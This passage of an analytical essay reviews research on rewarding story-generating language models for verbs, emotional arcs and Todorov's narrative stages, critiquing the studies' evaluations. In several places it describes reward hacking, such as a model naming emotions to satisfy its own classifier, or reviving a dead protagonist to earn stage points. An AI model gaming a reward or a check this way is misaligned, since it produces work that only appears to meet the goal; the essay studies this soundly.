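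The verb classes were also as loose a test as before. KG-DQN's printed story for "admire" ends with "Hedgwick believes that Blake will survive", and "believe" belongs to the class. Its story for "discover" ends with "Blake goes to see Blake", which presumably counted as a discovery because VerbNet's *discover-84* includes "see", "hear" and "guess". The DQN without the graph produced a story with an actual discovery, but it goes straight from an opening about a tobacco company to "Cameron, in Millennia time, discovers the truth", the kind of jump to the ending that the verb groups were supposed to prevent.

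### What readers preferred

Alabdulkarim and colleagues recruited 64 people through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and gave each person five pairs of stories. Both stories in a pair had the same opening. Participants chose the better story or declared a tie on four criteria: grammar, avoiding repetition, whether events came in a plausible order, and whether sentences made sense next to their neighbours ("local causality"). The last two were proxies for coherence. No criterion covered enjoyment or overall quality.

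In the table below, "6–39" means that 6% preferred the first system and 39% the second. The remaining 55% declared a tie.

| First system – second system | Goal | Grammar | Avoids repetition | Plausible order | Local causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-RS – baseline | admire | 6–39 | 35–19 | 19–32 | 16–39 |
| GPT2-RS – baseline | discover | 16–52 | 63–26 | 23–48 | 16–55 |
| KG-DQN – baseline | admire | 58–13 | 29–26 | 61–19 | 61–19 |
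| KG-DQN – baseline | discover | 72–9 | 34–9 | 45–23 | 50–13 |
| Combined – KG-DQN | admire | 25–61 | 26–39 | 10–45 | 10–61 |
| Combined – KG-DQN | discover | 13–50 | 13–25 | 16–56 | 16–56 |

GPT2-RS reached its goals about twice as often as the baseline, but readers thought its stories were worse on everything except repetition. The combined system had the highest goal rate, but readers judged its stories worse than KG-DQN's on every criterion, including repetition, even though the automatic count had found fewer repeated phrases in the combined system's stories. KG-DQN beat the baseline on every criterion, so a high goal rate didn't necessarily make stories worse.

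These percentages come from only 31 or 32 ratings each. The paper marks every comparison as significant at the 1% level, even one in which each side got 29.03%, so its significance marks are unreliable. Pooling the two goals gives more reliable counts. Readers who expressed a preference favoured the baseline over GPT2-RS by about 28 to 7 on grammar and 29 to 10 on local causality, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The baseline's 25 to 13 lead on plausible order is less certain. KG-DQN led the baseline by about 33 to 13 on order and 35 to 10 on local causality.

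These ratings probably also cover a small number of stories. The number of openings is given as 80 in the paper's text and eight in the results caption. Both numbers would fit if each of the ten comparisons used eight pairs.

The evidence that the knowledge graph helps is weak. Alabdulkarim and colleagues credit it with much of KG-DQN's success, but when readers compared KG-DQN with the version that had no graph, none of the differences was clearly larger than chance. For "discover", readers preferred the version without the graph on local causality, by 44% to 28%. The version with the graph also had about five times as many trainable parameters, so even a clear preference for it could have been due to its size rather than the graph.

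### Did training damage the writer?

The obvious explanation for GPT2-RS's poor ratings is that training damaged its English. One of its printed stories includes "i kept from murdered like an fleas". The reward depended only on the verb, so only the penalty for straying constrained the rest of the sentence. Current models can have a related problem. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes models whose reasoning becomes ungrammatical or even illegible after training that rewards only correct final answers and does not constrain the wording of the reasoning.

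However, GPT2-RS's perplexity stayed close to the baseline's 39.4, at 40.0 for "admire" and 39.0 for "discover". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, so it could fail to reflect some damage to the model's own writing, but a badly broken model would normally have a much higher perplexity.

Two differences in how the systems produced their stories could also have lowered the ratings. First, both printed GPT2-RS stories are missing the end of their first sentence. One has "watched by a Rogues ran away" where the other systems have "watched by a Rogues general and a guard". The prompts printed under the stories break off at the same place, so GPT2-RS apparently had to continue from an incomplete sentence. If readers saw many stories like this, they would have rated the grammar lower regardless of the training.

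The sampling may also have differed. During training, GPT2-RS drew each word from its 1,000 most likely options, a setting Alabdulkarim and colleagues chose to reduce repetition. Such a wide choice also lets in more odd words. If GPT2-RS kept this setting for the test stories and the baseline used a narrower one, that difference alone could explain both the strange wording and much of the fall in repetition.

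The comparison between KG-DQN and the combined system is the best controlled in the study. Both used the same selector and goals, their stories were about equally long, and the combined system's printed stories have complete openings. Only the writer differed, and readers clearly preferred the stories from the untrained writer. This is good evidence that something about the GPT2-RS writer made stories worse, even when a selector picked its best candidates. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause was changes in the model or a change in sampling. Running the baseline and GPT2-RS with the same sampling settings and complete openings would show which it was.

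### Why selection did better than the baseline

KG-DQN's win over the baseline has more possible causes, because the two systems differed in several ways at once.

Length is a serious alternative explanation. KG-DQN's stories stopped after four or five sentences, while the baseline's had about fifteen. A short story has fewer chances to contradict itself, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues noticed that stories wandered further from their topic as they got longer. The procedure was supposed to end every story at its goal, but the baseline's printed tobacco story contains "They find a small explosion" in its fourth sentence and then continues for more than ten others, mostly about people being captured or questioned. Cutting the baseline's stories to five sentences before showing them to readers would have been an easy control. Length can't explain everything, though, since GPT2-RS's stories were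 also much shorter than the baseline's and readers liked them less.

The grammar result is probably due largely to the program that discarded incomplete and verbless candidates, since the Q-network's reward did not cover grammar. The baseline's tobacco story includes the fragment "Riley and held", which that program should have discarded.

Selection can also improve coherence without any goal. *Using Language Models in Causal Story Generation* (Li, 2020), a thesis from the same laboratory, filtered GPT-2's candidate sentences with rules derived from VerbNet. The rules tracked the story's state and rejected sentences that contradicted it, such as one in which somebody kills an object that isn't alive. The program then picked at random among the remaining candidates. It used no reinforcement learning and had no required ending, yet readers rated the filtered stories above unfiltered ones for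 keeping to a single plotline and ordering events sensibly. KG-DQN chose by a different rule, but Li's result makes it plausible that careful selection contributed to its ratings, in addition to any effect of length.

The choice of openings probably doesn't explain why GPT2-RS lost. Readers only saw stories from openings on which all the trained systems had reached the goal. GPT2-RS had reached it on only a minority of openings, so this selection should have favored it, if anything. The selection also removed more than half of KG-DQN's stories, because GPT2-RS had failed on those openings, but few of the removed stories can have been failures by KG-DQN, which rarely failed. The remaining openings may have been easier than average, but the baseline was given the same ones.

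### Is selecting safer than training?

Selecting from n candidates can make a sentence at most n times as likely, whereas training can make it nearly certain. For example, if the writer gives a sentence a 0.1% chance, it will appear among 25 candidates no more than 2.5% of the time, however highly the selector scores it.

Researchers often measure this kind of change by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every text the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. Picking the top-scoring of n candidates gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 2.26 for n = 25. GPT2-RS was trained with a penalty set for a target divergence of 6, but its steady perplexity suggests that it may not have reached that.

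A smaller change isn't necessarily a better one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared selection with PPO using the same reward models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a larger reward model as the standard of true quality. PPO moved much further from the starting model to get the same score, but at equal scores the two methods had fairly similar true quality. PPO lagged at first and later reached a slightly higher peak. Both methods eventually made the outputs worse. On this evidence, selection is gentler mainly because it usually optimises less, and using enough candidates can remove that advantage. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same danger in a frozen robot-control model, where selecting from more candidates increasingly favoured actions whose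 predicted scores were too high.

How far it pays to go depends on how much the score reveals about quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the improvement from a score learned from people's choices between pairs of outputs. The ceiling grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of choices and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original model brings no more benefit. The verb reward isn't learned from readers' choices, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but the reasoning carries over. Statistics about which verbs come before "admire" contain very little information about what readers like, and neither more candidates nor more training can add any.

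Changing the model itself can work when the reward is more informative. *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Castricato, Havrilla et al., 2022) used PPO to train a larger GPT-2, with a reward from a model that had learned to match story passages with written critiques. In early attempts, GPT-2 sometimes exploited the reward and its output collapsed, and sometimes it learned nothing. Basing the reward on a few distinct categories helped. Participants then identified the intended topic in 61.5% of passages, compared with 48.9% for a prompted model more than 20 times as large. They weren't asked about coherence, so this reward may still have had a drawback like the one GPT2-RS's readers noticed.

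## Rewarding a chosen sequence of emotions

Rewarding how the main character feels at the beginning, middle and end covers the whole story and leaves the model free to choose the events, whereas rewarding a single kind of event ignores most of the story.

The idea goes back to the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who drew stories as curves of good and ill fortune and thought computers could handle such simple shapes. Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016), in *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*, looked for the curves in 1,327 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Their program takes a window of 10,000 words, averages happiness ratings for the individual words in it, and slides the window through the book. The averages form a curve, which they call the book's emotional arc. They found support for six shapes:

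- rags to riches, which climbs throughout
- tragedy, which sinks throughout
- man in a hole, which sinks and then recovers
- Icarus, which climbs and then sinks
- Cinderella, which climbs, sinks and climbs again
- Oedipus, which sinks, recovers and sinks again

### Where the six shapes come from

The main method, singular value decomposition, finds a few basic curves that can be added in different amounts to reproduce all the arcs. The first curve slopes one way, the second turns once and the third turns twice. Each can be upright or upside down, so three curves give six shapes. Electric Literature's *Data Analysis of Novels Reveals… Nothing New* objected that these "building blocks" amount to rising and falling. Reagan and colleagues also grouped the books using two other methods, but one of them, a type of neural network, produced every shape except Cinderella.

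Ben Schmidt criticised an earlier version of the study in Sapping Attention's *Plot arceology 2016* (2016). He checked 50 randomly chosen texts from it and found that only 20 were single novels or short stories. The published version filters its texts more strictly, but one of its two closest matches for rags to riches is still a volume about the controversy over *The Picture of Dorian Gray*.

Schmidt's other main objection was to the comparison with chance. Reagan and colleagues found that real books had much stronger arcs than versions of them with the words shuffled. Schmidt thought the comparison should be with a random walk, a series that drifts up and down with no plan. Scott Enderle, commenting on the post, reported that he could reproduce most of the results from random noise.

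The sliding window makes this plausible. If a program samples a 50,000-word novel at 100 points, the window moves about 400 words each time, so neighbouring windows share 96% of their words. Any text will then produce a curve that changes gradually, and decomposing a collection of such curves tends to give smooth waves with no turns, one turn, two turns and so on. The six shapes could therefore come from almost any collection of texts whose mood drifts, although the stronger arcs in real books show that their mood changes over long stretches.

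*Commodius vici of recirculation* (2015) pointed out a similar problem in an earlier tool. The tool's smoothing method assumed that every curve repeats, so it could not represent a story that goes from bad to worse.

### Common shapes and good stories

Reagan and colleagues distinguish an arc from a plot because very different events can produce the same fall in mood. An arc may not even be enough to tell broad genres apart. Ted Underwood, another commenter on Schmidt's post, had casually tried to tell Shakespeare's tragedies from his comedies by their sentiment curves and got no significant result.

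*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) argues that emotional arcs are a real element of structure, perhaps more important than plot, because novels by Virginia Woolf and Marcel Proust have strong arcs and very little plot. This is a reasonable case for paying attention to arcs, but it doesn't make a common arc a sign of quality. If most books, good and bad, follow one of six shapes, a reader can learn almost nothing about a book's quality from the fact that it follows one. In the Gutenberg data, the most common shapes were not the most downloaded, though downloads are a poor measure of quality because a book assigned to students can get thousands of them.

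It is safer to let a user choose the arc, as a sequence of emotions, and have the program try to write a story that follows it. Brahman and Chaturvedi (2020) trained GPT-2 to do this in *Modeling Protagonist Emotions for Emotion-Aware Storytelling*.

### Labelling stories with emotions

The training data was ROCStories, a collection of 98,162 five-sentence stories about everyday life. An arc is a sequence of three emotions for the protagonist, one for the first sentence, one for the middle three sentences and one for the last. Each emotion is anger, fear, joy, sadness or neutral, which gives 125 possible arcs.

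Averaging word ratings would not work here. Reagan and colleagues warn that such methods usually do worse than random guessing on individual sentences. The protagonist's feelings can also differ from the tone of the words. "My boss was very angry and decided to fire me" expresses anger, but its narrator is probably upset.

Brahman and Chaturvedi therefore used COMET, a language model trained to infer the likely causes and effects of everyday events, including how people react to them. Their program treats the most frequently mentioned character as the protagonist and uses COMET to infer that character's reaction to each sentence. In a story where Iris hires a babysitter who never turns up, the reaction for the middle section is "annoyed". The program then uses a word list to convert each reaction into one of the five emotions.

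Once every story was labelled, the simplest approach was to put the arc in front of the title and train GPT-2 to continue with the story, which produced the supervised model. Two other models started from the same kind of training and then went through reinforcement learning, each with a different reward.

### Two rewards for following an arc

The first reward compares COMET's five reactions with the three requested emotions. Suppose the request is joy, anger, sadness and the reactions are "excited", "curious", "annoyed", "disappointed" and "sad". The program can delete "curious" and "disappointed" and match the other three in order. The score depends on how similar each phrase is to its emotion, measured by the distance between their word vectors. These are lists of numbers derived from the contexts in which words appear. Opposites such as "happy" and "sad" appear in similar contexts, so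 this distance is an imprecise measure of how similar two emotions are. That may be why the scores in the experiment cover a narrow range.

The second reward uses a classifier, a program that gives the probability of each emotion in a piece of text. It first learned from 6,857 tweets that people had labelled, and then from the stories that the COMET program had labelled. The reward is

r = (1/3) Σ p(eⱼ | xⱼ)

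where xⱼ is the beginning, middle or end of the story and eⱼ is the emotion requested for it. If the request for Mara's story were joy, sadness, joy, and the classifier gave these probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the reward would be 0.7.

For each request the model writes two stories. It samples one, yˢ, and builds the other, ŷ, by taking the most likely word every time. Training minimises

L_RL = −(r(yˢ) − r(ŷ)) Σ log p(yᵢˢ | earlier words)

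If the sampled story scores 0.7 and the second story scores 0.6, training makes every word of the sampled story more likely. The second story's score serves as the baseline, as the group average does in GRPO. Unlike the verb rewards, this reward applies to a complete story.

Brahman and Chaturvedi expected that training on the reward alone could damage fluency, so they used a mixed loss:

L = γ L_RL + (1 − γ) L_ML

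L_ML is the ordinary loss for predicting the human-written stories, and γ is 0.97. L_RL is multiplied by the difference between two rewards, which is usually small, so the reward has less influence than it would with γ alone. If the difference is 0.1, the reward term has a weight of 0.097 against 0.03 for the human stories, or about three to one. So the model kept learning from real stories throughout training, whereas GPT2-RS had only a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The experiment included no model trained on the reward alone, so it doesn't show how much mixing the two losses helped.

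### A structural reward that helped

Arc accuracy is the share of stories in which the classifier finds all three requested emotions in the right places.

| | Arc accuracy | Classifier reward | COMET reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, not given the arc | 17.3% | 47.9 | 69.0 | 12.2 |
| Supervised | 31.3% | 62.9 | 74.1 | 11.1 |
| Trained on the COMET reward | 33.6% | 63.9 | 76.6 | 12.0 |
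| Trained on the classifier reward | 37.6% | 67.6 | 75.9 | 11.3 |

Giving the model the arc raised accuracy by 14 points, and the classifier reward raised it by another 6. Perplexity stayed low, but the models given the arc had an advantage on this measure because the arc contained information about the story they had to predict.

Stories that are joyful throughout make up 34% of the training data. If the test stories have the same mix, a model that ignored the requested arc and always wrote a recognisably joyful story would score about 34% accuracy, more than the supervised model. The model trained on the classifier reward wasn't just doing this, because it beat the others on nearly all of the ten most common arcs.

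But 100% was probably not achievable. The classifier often disagreed with the COMET labels that defined the requested arcs, so even many of the original human-written stories would have failed. Scoring those stories would have given a useful ceiling.

For the human evaluation, Brahman and Chaturvedi used 100 titles and arcs and had three people judge each pair of stories. The judges rated each story from 0 to 3 on how well it followed the arc and on content quality, which covered fluency, logical coherence and relevance to the title. They then chose the better story overall. The table compares the model trained on the classifier reward with each of the others.

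| Compared with | Preferred | Other preferred | Tie | Difference in following the arc | Difference in content quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, not given the arc | 60% | 22% | 18% | +0.76 | +0.25 |
| Supervised | 50% | 34% | 16% | +0.28 | +0.14 |
| Trained on the COMET reward | 52% | 38% | 10% | +0.20 | +0.15 |

The comparison with the supervised model is the fairest test of the reward, because both models received the arc. Judges clearly preferred the rewarded model's stories, by roughly 151 judgments to 102. But they could see the requested arc, and their instructions told them to consider it when choosing. In the worked example in those instructions, both stories were fluent and coherent, and the one that followed the arc better won. The overall preference is therefore partly another measure of how well the stories followed the arc.

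The content ratings matter more for story quality. They rose slightly in every comparison, whereas GPT2-RS lost to its baseline on grammar and both measures of coherence. Judges who liked how a story followed its arc may also have rated its content generously, but there is no sign that rewarding the arc made the stories worse. An arc may even serve as a rough plot, because a story that moves from joy to sadness and back needs something to go wrong and then get better.

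### Testing with the instrument that gave the reward

Arc accuracy is measured by the same classifier that supplied the reward, which is a common flaw in work of this kind. Suppose 40 of 100 stories follow their arcs, and the classifier passes 35 of these and 5 of the others, for a score of 40%. In training, the model then learns to end stories with "She smiled", which the classifier always labels as joy. The classifier still passes 35 of the stories that follow their arcs, but now passes 15 of the others. The score rises to 50% although no more stories follow their arcs.

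Mechanical Turk workers agreed with the classifier on 70% of 250 sentences from human-written stories, a respectable rate for a task with five answers. Agreement could be lower on stories by a model trained to score well, because the model can learn to exploit any classifier errors that raise its score.

Scoring each trained model on both rewards partly checks whether its gains came from quirks of the reward it was trained on. Each model did best on its own reward, as one would expect if some of the gain came from such quirks. But the gains also carried over to the other reward. The model trained on the classifier reward scored 1.8 points higher than the supervised model on the COMET reward, about 70% of the 2.5-point gain from training on the COMET reward itself. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the classifier learned from COMET's labels, so the two probably share some mistakes.

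A simple word count also showed an improvement. The share of stories with a listed word for the right emotion in all three parts rose from 7.3% with supervised training to 10.1% with the classifier reward. This suggests that the model raised its score partly by naming the emotion. One printed story ends "Tina felt very sad" and another has its hero "so happy to have his wedding over". Together with the human ratings, these checks make it fairly safe to say that the stories followed their arcs better, but the 6-point gain may overstate the improvement.

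The same difficulty affects systems that don't train on the score. *SENSE* (2026) describes a program that uses valence (how positive or negative an emotion is) to guide the writing of visual novels, a kind of illustrated interactive story. In one test, 23.6% of the full system's sentences had strong valence, compared with 15.3% of the baseline's. This shows that the guidance worked as designed, but not that it improved the stories. LLM judges also rated the full system highest for empathy and overall quality. Those ratings are a different measure from the valence count, but they don't come from human readers.

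A better test would use an emotion classifier trained on separate human labels, and some readers would judge the stories without seeing the requested arcs.

### The campfire story

One printed story from the model trained on the classifier reward shows what an emotional arc leaves out. The title is "fire injuries" and the requested arc is joy, sadness, joy. Some friends go camping, drive a van to the woods and decide to light a campfire. The next sentence is "While driving around, our tire popped and the fire started." They call the fire department, which puts the fire out.

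The story fits the emotional arc well, since a camping trip is pleasant, an accident is upsetting and a rescue is a relief. But the friends had already reached the woods, so it isn't clear why they are driving again, and a burst tyre wouldn't light a campfire. The title also implies an injury, but nobody is injured.

The reward doesn't discourage this, because it adds up three probabilities that each depend on one part of the story, and never compares the parts. A story with a happy opening about Mara's key, a sad middle about a cancelled flight and a happy ending about a stranger's wedding would get the same reward as a coherent story with the same three probabilities. Any coherence the stories have must come from GPT-2's original training and from the human stories in the mixed loss.

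A five-sentence story also has little room to become incoherent. A three-part arc gives some guidance for almost every sentence in it, but in a novel each part would cover a hundred pages or more. Brahman and Chaturvedi's result is encouraging for very short stories, but it is little evidence of whether the same reward would keep a long story coherent.

### Arcs and turning points in GPT-4's stories

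By 2024 language models could write fluent stories several pages long, and researchers could ask for an arc in the prompt. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared film synopses from Wikipedia with synopses that GPT-4 wrote from the same titles, genres and opening situations. Sixteen trained annotators labelled the arcs and the main turning points in 440 of the synopses.

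GPT-4's stories were strongly skewed towards happy endings. More than half were of the man-in-a-hole type, also the most common type among the human stories. Simple falls made up 14.6% of the human stories and 1.3% of GPT-4's, while simple rises made up 4.4% of the human stories and 13.0% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also put the major setback and the climax too early. Although GPT-4 most often used the shape most common in human stories, its protagonists' emotions were less intense than those in the human stories, especially in the second half.

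Stories followed the requested arc only 54% of the time on average, ranging from 71% for "man in a hole" to 33% for "Cinderella" and for a simple fall. Readers sometimes noticed when a story did follow its arc. One annotator, who had complained about relentlessly positive plots, praised a story in which a ghostly woman seems to be guiding a man out of a fire but is leading him to his death.

Tian and colleagues got better results by planning turning points. They asked GPT-4 for an outline that marked the point of no return, the major setback and the climax, and then for the full story. Readers ranked this version best of three 43.8% of the time, compared with 13.5% for stories from an ordinary outline. In the third version, the setback and climax came from the human-written synopsis. Readers ranked it best about as often (44.9%), but the borrowed events sometimes made the plot illogical.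 As in the campfire example, a required element was present but nothing led up to it. Turning points have one advantage over emotions. They are events, so a plan has to include what happens as well as how it feels.

### Whether current models still differ

The GPT-4 in that study dates from June 2023, and its stories are a poor guide to those of later models, but some of the pattern has lasted. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that science fiction by language models still had more positive relationships between characters than human science fiction.

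Tian and colleagues suspected that the cheerfulness came from training on human preferences. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea by having versions of OLMo 32B from four successive stages of training continue stories from *The New Yorker*. The table gives the approximate share of sentences with each kind of emotion.

| | Conflict | Surprise and curiosity | Neutral |
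|---|---|---|---|
| Human continuations | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Model before post-training | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Model after all stages | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

The model's stories went from far too much conflict to far too little during post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the first stage, so the stories became muted rather than simply happier. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether they noticed the change, and they make no claim about the stories' quality.

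*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 10,272 prompts derived from published short stories. An LLM labelled the features of each story, and its labels agreed well with human ones in a check. The models' stories lacked subplots more often than human stories did (79% against 57%), ended more often with a character reaching some inner understanding (47% against 27%), and jumped around less in time.

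Not all of these models still write positive stories. Russell and colleagues found that 88% of Gemini's stories had bleak, oppressive settings, yet Gemini also wrote the tidiest endings. Rewarding darker emotions would do little to improve a model like this, because its stories are already dark and their remaining differences from human fiction are in how the plot unfolds.

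## Rewarding the number of narrative stages

Unlike emotional arcs, narrative stages require particular kinds of events, such as something upsetting an ordinary situation and somebody trying to put it right. Liu and colleagues, whose survey found no established reinforcement learning method for writing stories, propose one in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026). It rewards a language model for the number of narrative stages in its stories. This is the strongest case for a structural reward, because it produced better stories than every other method they tested, including a reward aimed more directly at quality. But some stories in the same data have all the stages and make no sense.

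### Five stages and a score

The stages come from Tzvetan Todorov's *Two Principles of Narrative* (1971), an essay that tests which events a story can't do without. Todorov retold a Russian folktale, "The Swan-Geese", leaving out some of its opening events, such as the parents forbidding a girl to stray from the house. It was still essentially the same narrative. If he had left out the geese kidnapping a boy, or the girl going to look for him, there would have been no narrative or a different one. He concluded that the tale has five obligatory elements, which a very short story can also contain:

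- **Equilibrium:** Tom cycles to work every day.
- **Disruption:** One morning his bicycle is gone.
- **Recognition:** He sees the cut lock and realises that someone has stolen it.
- **Attempt to resolve the disruption:** He asks the nearby shops for their camera footage.
- **New equilibrium:** The footage shows nothing, and he gets used to taking the bus.

Liu and colleagues turn the stages into a score from 1 to 5, which they call narrativity:

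score = min(s + 1, 5)

where s is the number of different stages in the text. A text with no disruption scores 1, whatever else it contains. Tom's story scores 5, and it would still score 5 without its first or last sentence, because four stages are enough for full marks. Liu and colleagues didn't want to penalise stories that begin in the middle of the action or end on a cliffhanger.

The rule about disruptions can change a story's score a lot. When three people scored a story about a dull work trip to Boston, one found no disruption and gave it 1, while the other two gave it 4. The score also doesn't measure whether the stages fit together. If Tom's story ended with "He cycles to work as usual", a reader could still label that sentence a new equilibrium.

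### Retelling a story with one sentence changed

The models had to rewrite endings from TimeTravel, a dataset based on the five-sentence ROCStories that Brahman and Chaturvedi used. Each task keeps the first sentence of a story and replaces the second with one that changes the situation, and the model writes a new ending. In one story, Max and May challenge each other to darts at a tavern, and May wins. In the changed version, they don't play darts because they aren't competitive, so the old ending no longer works. Liu and colleagues chose this task because a model given an open prompt can recall a story from its training data.

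They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, three fairly small models with downloadable weights. For each task, the model being trained wrote 16 endings, the LLM judge Selene scored each for narrative stages, and GRPO made the higher-scoring endings more likely. The method needs no human-written endings. Each training run took half an hour to four hours on a single processor.

The reward is a language model's estimate of the number of stages. The model, Selene, returned only that number, without listing the stages, because explanations would have made training too expensive.

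A different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, evaluated the results. Liu and colleagues had compared three candidate judges with human annotators on 200 endings. Gemini's stage scores correlated with the annotators' median at 0.50, about the same as a typical annotator's correlation with the other two (0.48). The correlation was 0.39 for Selene and 0.32 for the third judge, M-Prometheus.

Gemini also rated each ending from 1 to 3 on three criteria:

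- **Logical:** nothing in the text contradicts anything else in it.
- **Rational:** the events connect, so that a reader can interpret the whole text as a series of stages.
- **Complete:** the new version keeps the key stages of the original story.

An ending's overall quality is the lowest of these three ratings, since failing one criterion is enough to spoil a story.

### The stage reward came out best

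The table gives Gemini's average scores on 1,871 test stories. "Imitation" means ordinary training on human-written endings. The "overall reward" came from M-Prometheus, which judged the three quality criteria together.

| | Llama, stages | Llama, quality | Qwen, stages | Qwen, quality | Olmo, stages | Olmo, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.35 | 2.08 | 4.55 | 1.94 | 4.33 | 2.22 |
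| Examples in the prompt | 4.30 | 2.21 | 4.56 | 2.01 | 4.42 | 2.21 |
| Imitation | 4.69 | 2.26 | 4.69 | 2.32 | 4.65 | 2.21 |
| Overall reward | 4.53 | 2.40 | 4.36 | 2.02 | 4.46 | 2.33 |
| Stage reward | 4.73 | 2.55 | 4.89 | 2.52 | 4.90 | 2.43 |

Human-written endings averaged 4.72 for stages and 2.81 for quality.

The stage reward gave the highest quality for all three models. If Gemini gave nearly every ending either a 1 or a 3, these averages would mean that 39% to 53% of the untrained models' endings failed at least one criterion. The failure rate would be 22% to 28% with the stage reward and 9% for the human-written endings.

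Some of the improvement comes from how Liu and colleagues defined quality. Two of the three criteria refer to Todorov's stages, so a model that learns to produce stages has an advantage on them. The logical criterion is independent of the stages, and the stage reward clearly improved only Qwen's score on it, from 2.43 to 2.78. Llama and Olmo gained 0.05 or less. Most of the improvement for Llama and Qwen was on the rational criterion. This improvement is still valuable because the rational criterion covers whether events are causally connected, which the stage count doesn't.

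The choice of judge mattered as much as the choice of reward. When M-Prometheus replaced Selene as the judge for Llama's stage reward, the trained model had fewer stages (4.22) and slightly lower quality (2.06) than the untrained one. When Selene gave the overall reward, quality fell to 1.76. Of the four combinations of judge and reward, only the two in the table improved Llama. M-Prometheus may have scored stages too highly for its rewards to teach them. On the 200 annotated endings, it gave untrained Qwen and Olmo average stage scores of 4.88 and 4.76, which left little room for higher rewards, whereas Selene gave them 3.42 and 3.26.

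### More stages than the human writers

After training on the stage reward, Qwen and Olmo wrote story endings that scored about 4.9 for stages, higher than the human endings, but were rated well below them for quality. The stage score therefore does not measure quality. Imitation training also raised the stage score of Olmo's endings, from 4.33 to 4.65, without changing their quality.

The only test of human preference supports the same conclusion. For each of 50 stories, one reader compared endings by two versions of Llama, one trained by imitation and one trained on the stage reward, without knowing which model wrote which. The imitation model had the higher stage score on these stories (4.82 against 4.58), but the reader preferred the reward-trained model's ending for 36 of the 50 (72%), which is unlikely to be luck.

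Liu and colleagues conclude that the stage score works as a training reward but is not enough for evaluation, which must also cover whatever the task requires. The results support this, but the distinction between training and evaluation is not so clear. A reward is an evaluation applied thousands of times during training, so if the stage score does not detect a contradiction in a finished story, it also does not discourage that contradiction during training.

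### The passenger who survived

In the clearest example, Kimmy flies to Paris with her classmates, can't wait to see the museums, and goes shopping. In the changed version, her plane crashes into the ocean and kills everyone on board.

All three imitation-trained models kept the old ending almost word for word, so the dead passengers go shopping and see historical sites. Gemini gave these endings 3 out of 3 for completeness because they keep the stages of the original, but 1 for logic. Imitation training encourages such copying because the human writers often reused much of the original wording. Rewarding Llama directly for word overlap with the human endings lowered its logic rating to 2.01, compared with 2.32 after imitation training and 2.74 with no training.

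Some of these copies did get lower stage scores, with 1 for Llama's and Olmo's and 3 for Qwen's. The score was less reliable on the darts story. Llama's imitation-trained version changed the game to cards but kept the line "May threw even better than him", and Gemini gave it 5 for stages. Qwen's imitation-trained version also got 5 for stages, but 1 for logic.

Training on the stage reward produced a different mistake. Llama's Kimmy clings to debris as "the only survivor", is rescued and returns home a changed person. Qwen's Kimmy survives "miraculously" and explores Paris alone in memory of her classmates. Both endings scored 5 for stages and 1 for logic, since the plane crash had killed everyone. (The paper's main text credits the stage-trained Llama with a sensible ending about plane wreckage, but its appendix attributes that ending to the model trained on the overall reward.)

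The reward could encourage bringing a dead protagonist back. She can't recognise a problem or try to solve it while dead, so reviving her is a quick way to supply the missing stages. The human writer instead had Kimmy's parents plan her funeral, which earned full marks for both stages and quality.

Even endings that got full marks can read like a list of stages. In Qwen's darts ending, the friends order drinks and debate chess, and then "Max won, but May vowed to train. They vowed to rematch." Olmo's plane crash story ends with "The story closed with silent sorrow", which is closer to a label for a stage than an event. A few printed examples aren't enough to show how common this is, and LLM judges may rate this style more highly than readers do.

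### Why the reward may have worked

The reward suited the untrained models' most obvious weakness on this task. The changed sentence often cancels the story's main event, and a model can stay consistent by writing that nothing happened. For the darts story, the untrained Llama and Olmo wrote little more than that Max and May decided not to play. Counting stages gives such an ending a score of 1, which pushes the model to replace the missing event.

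A reward for quality can make stories less complete, since avoiding mistakes is easier when less happens. When M-Prometheus gave Llama the overall reward on a five-point scale instead of a three-point one, the model's endings became slightly more logical and rational than the human ones, but completeness fell from 2.53 to 2.06.

Unlike the count of discoveries in Mara's story, the stage score also has a ceiling, so adding events to a story with four stages doesn't raise the score. Liu and colleagues penalised endings more than three times as long as the original, to stop the model from adding stages just by writing more.

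As with the emotional arcs, it probably helped a great deal that the stories were short. A novel could contain all five stages in its first chapter and lack direction for the next thirty. Liu and colleagues did not test longer stories.

### When to stop, and who should judge

Stopping training early can prevent a model from exploiting a flawed reward, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists it among the standard defences. It depends on knowing when to stop. Liu and colleagues ended training once the average reward had stayed within 0.1 of the maximum for 200 steps. This rule stops training only after the model has learned to earn nearly the maximum reward, and it doesn't measure whether the stories are still improving.

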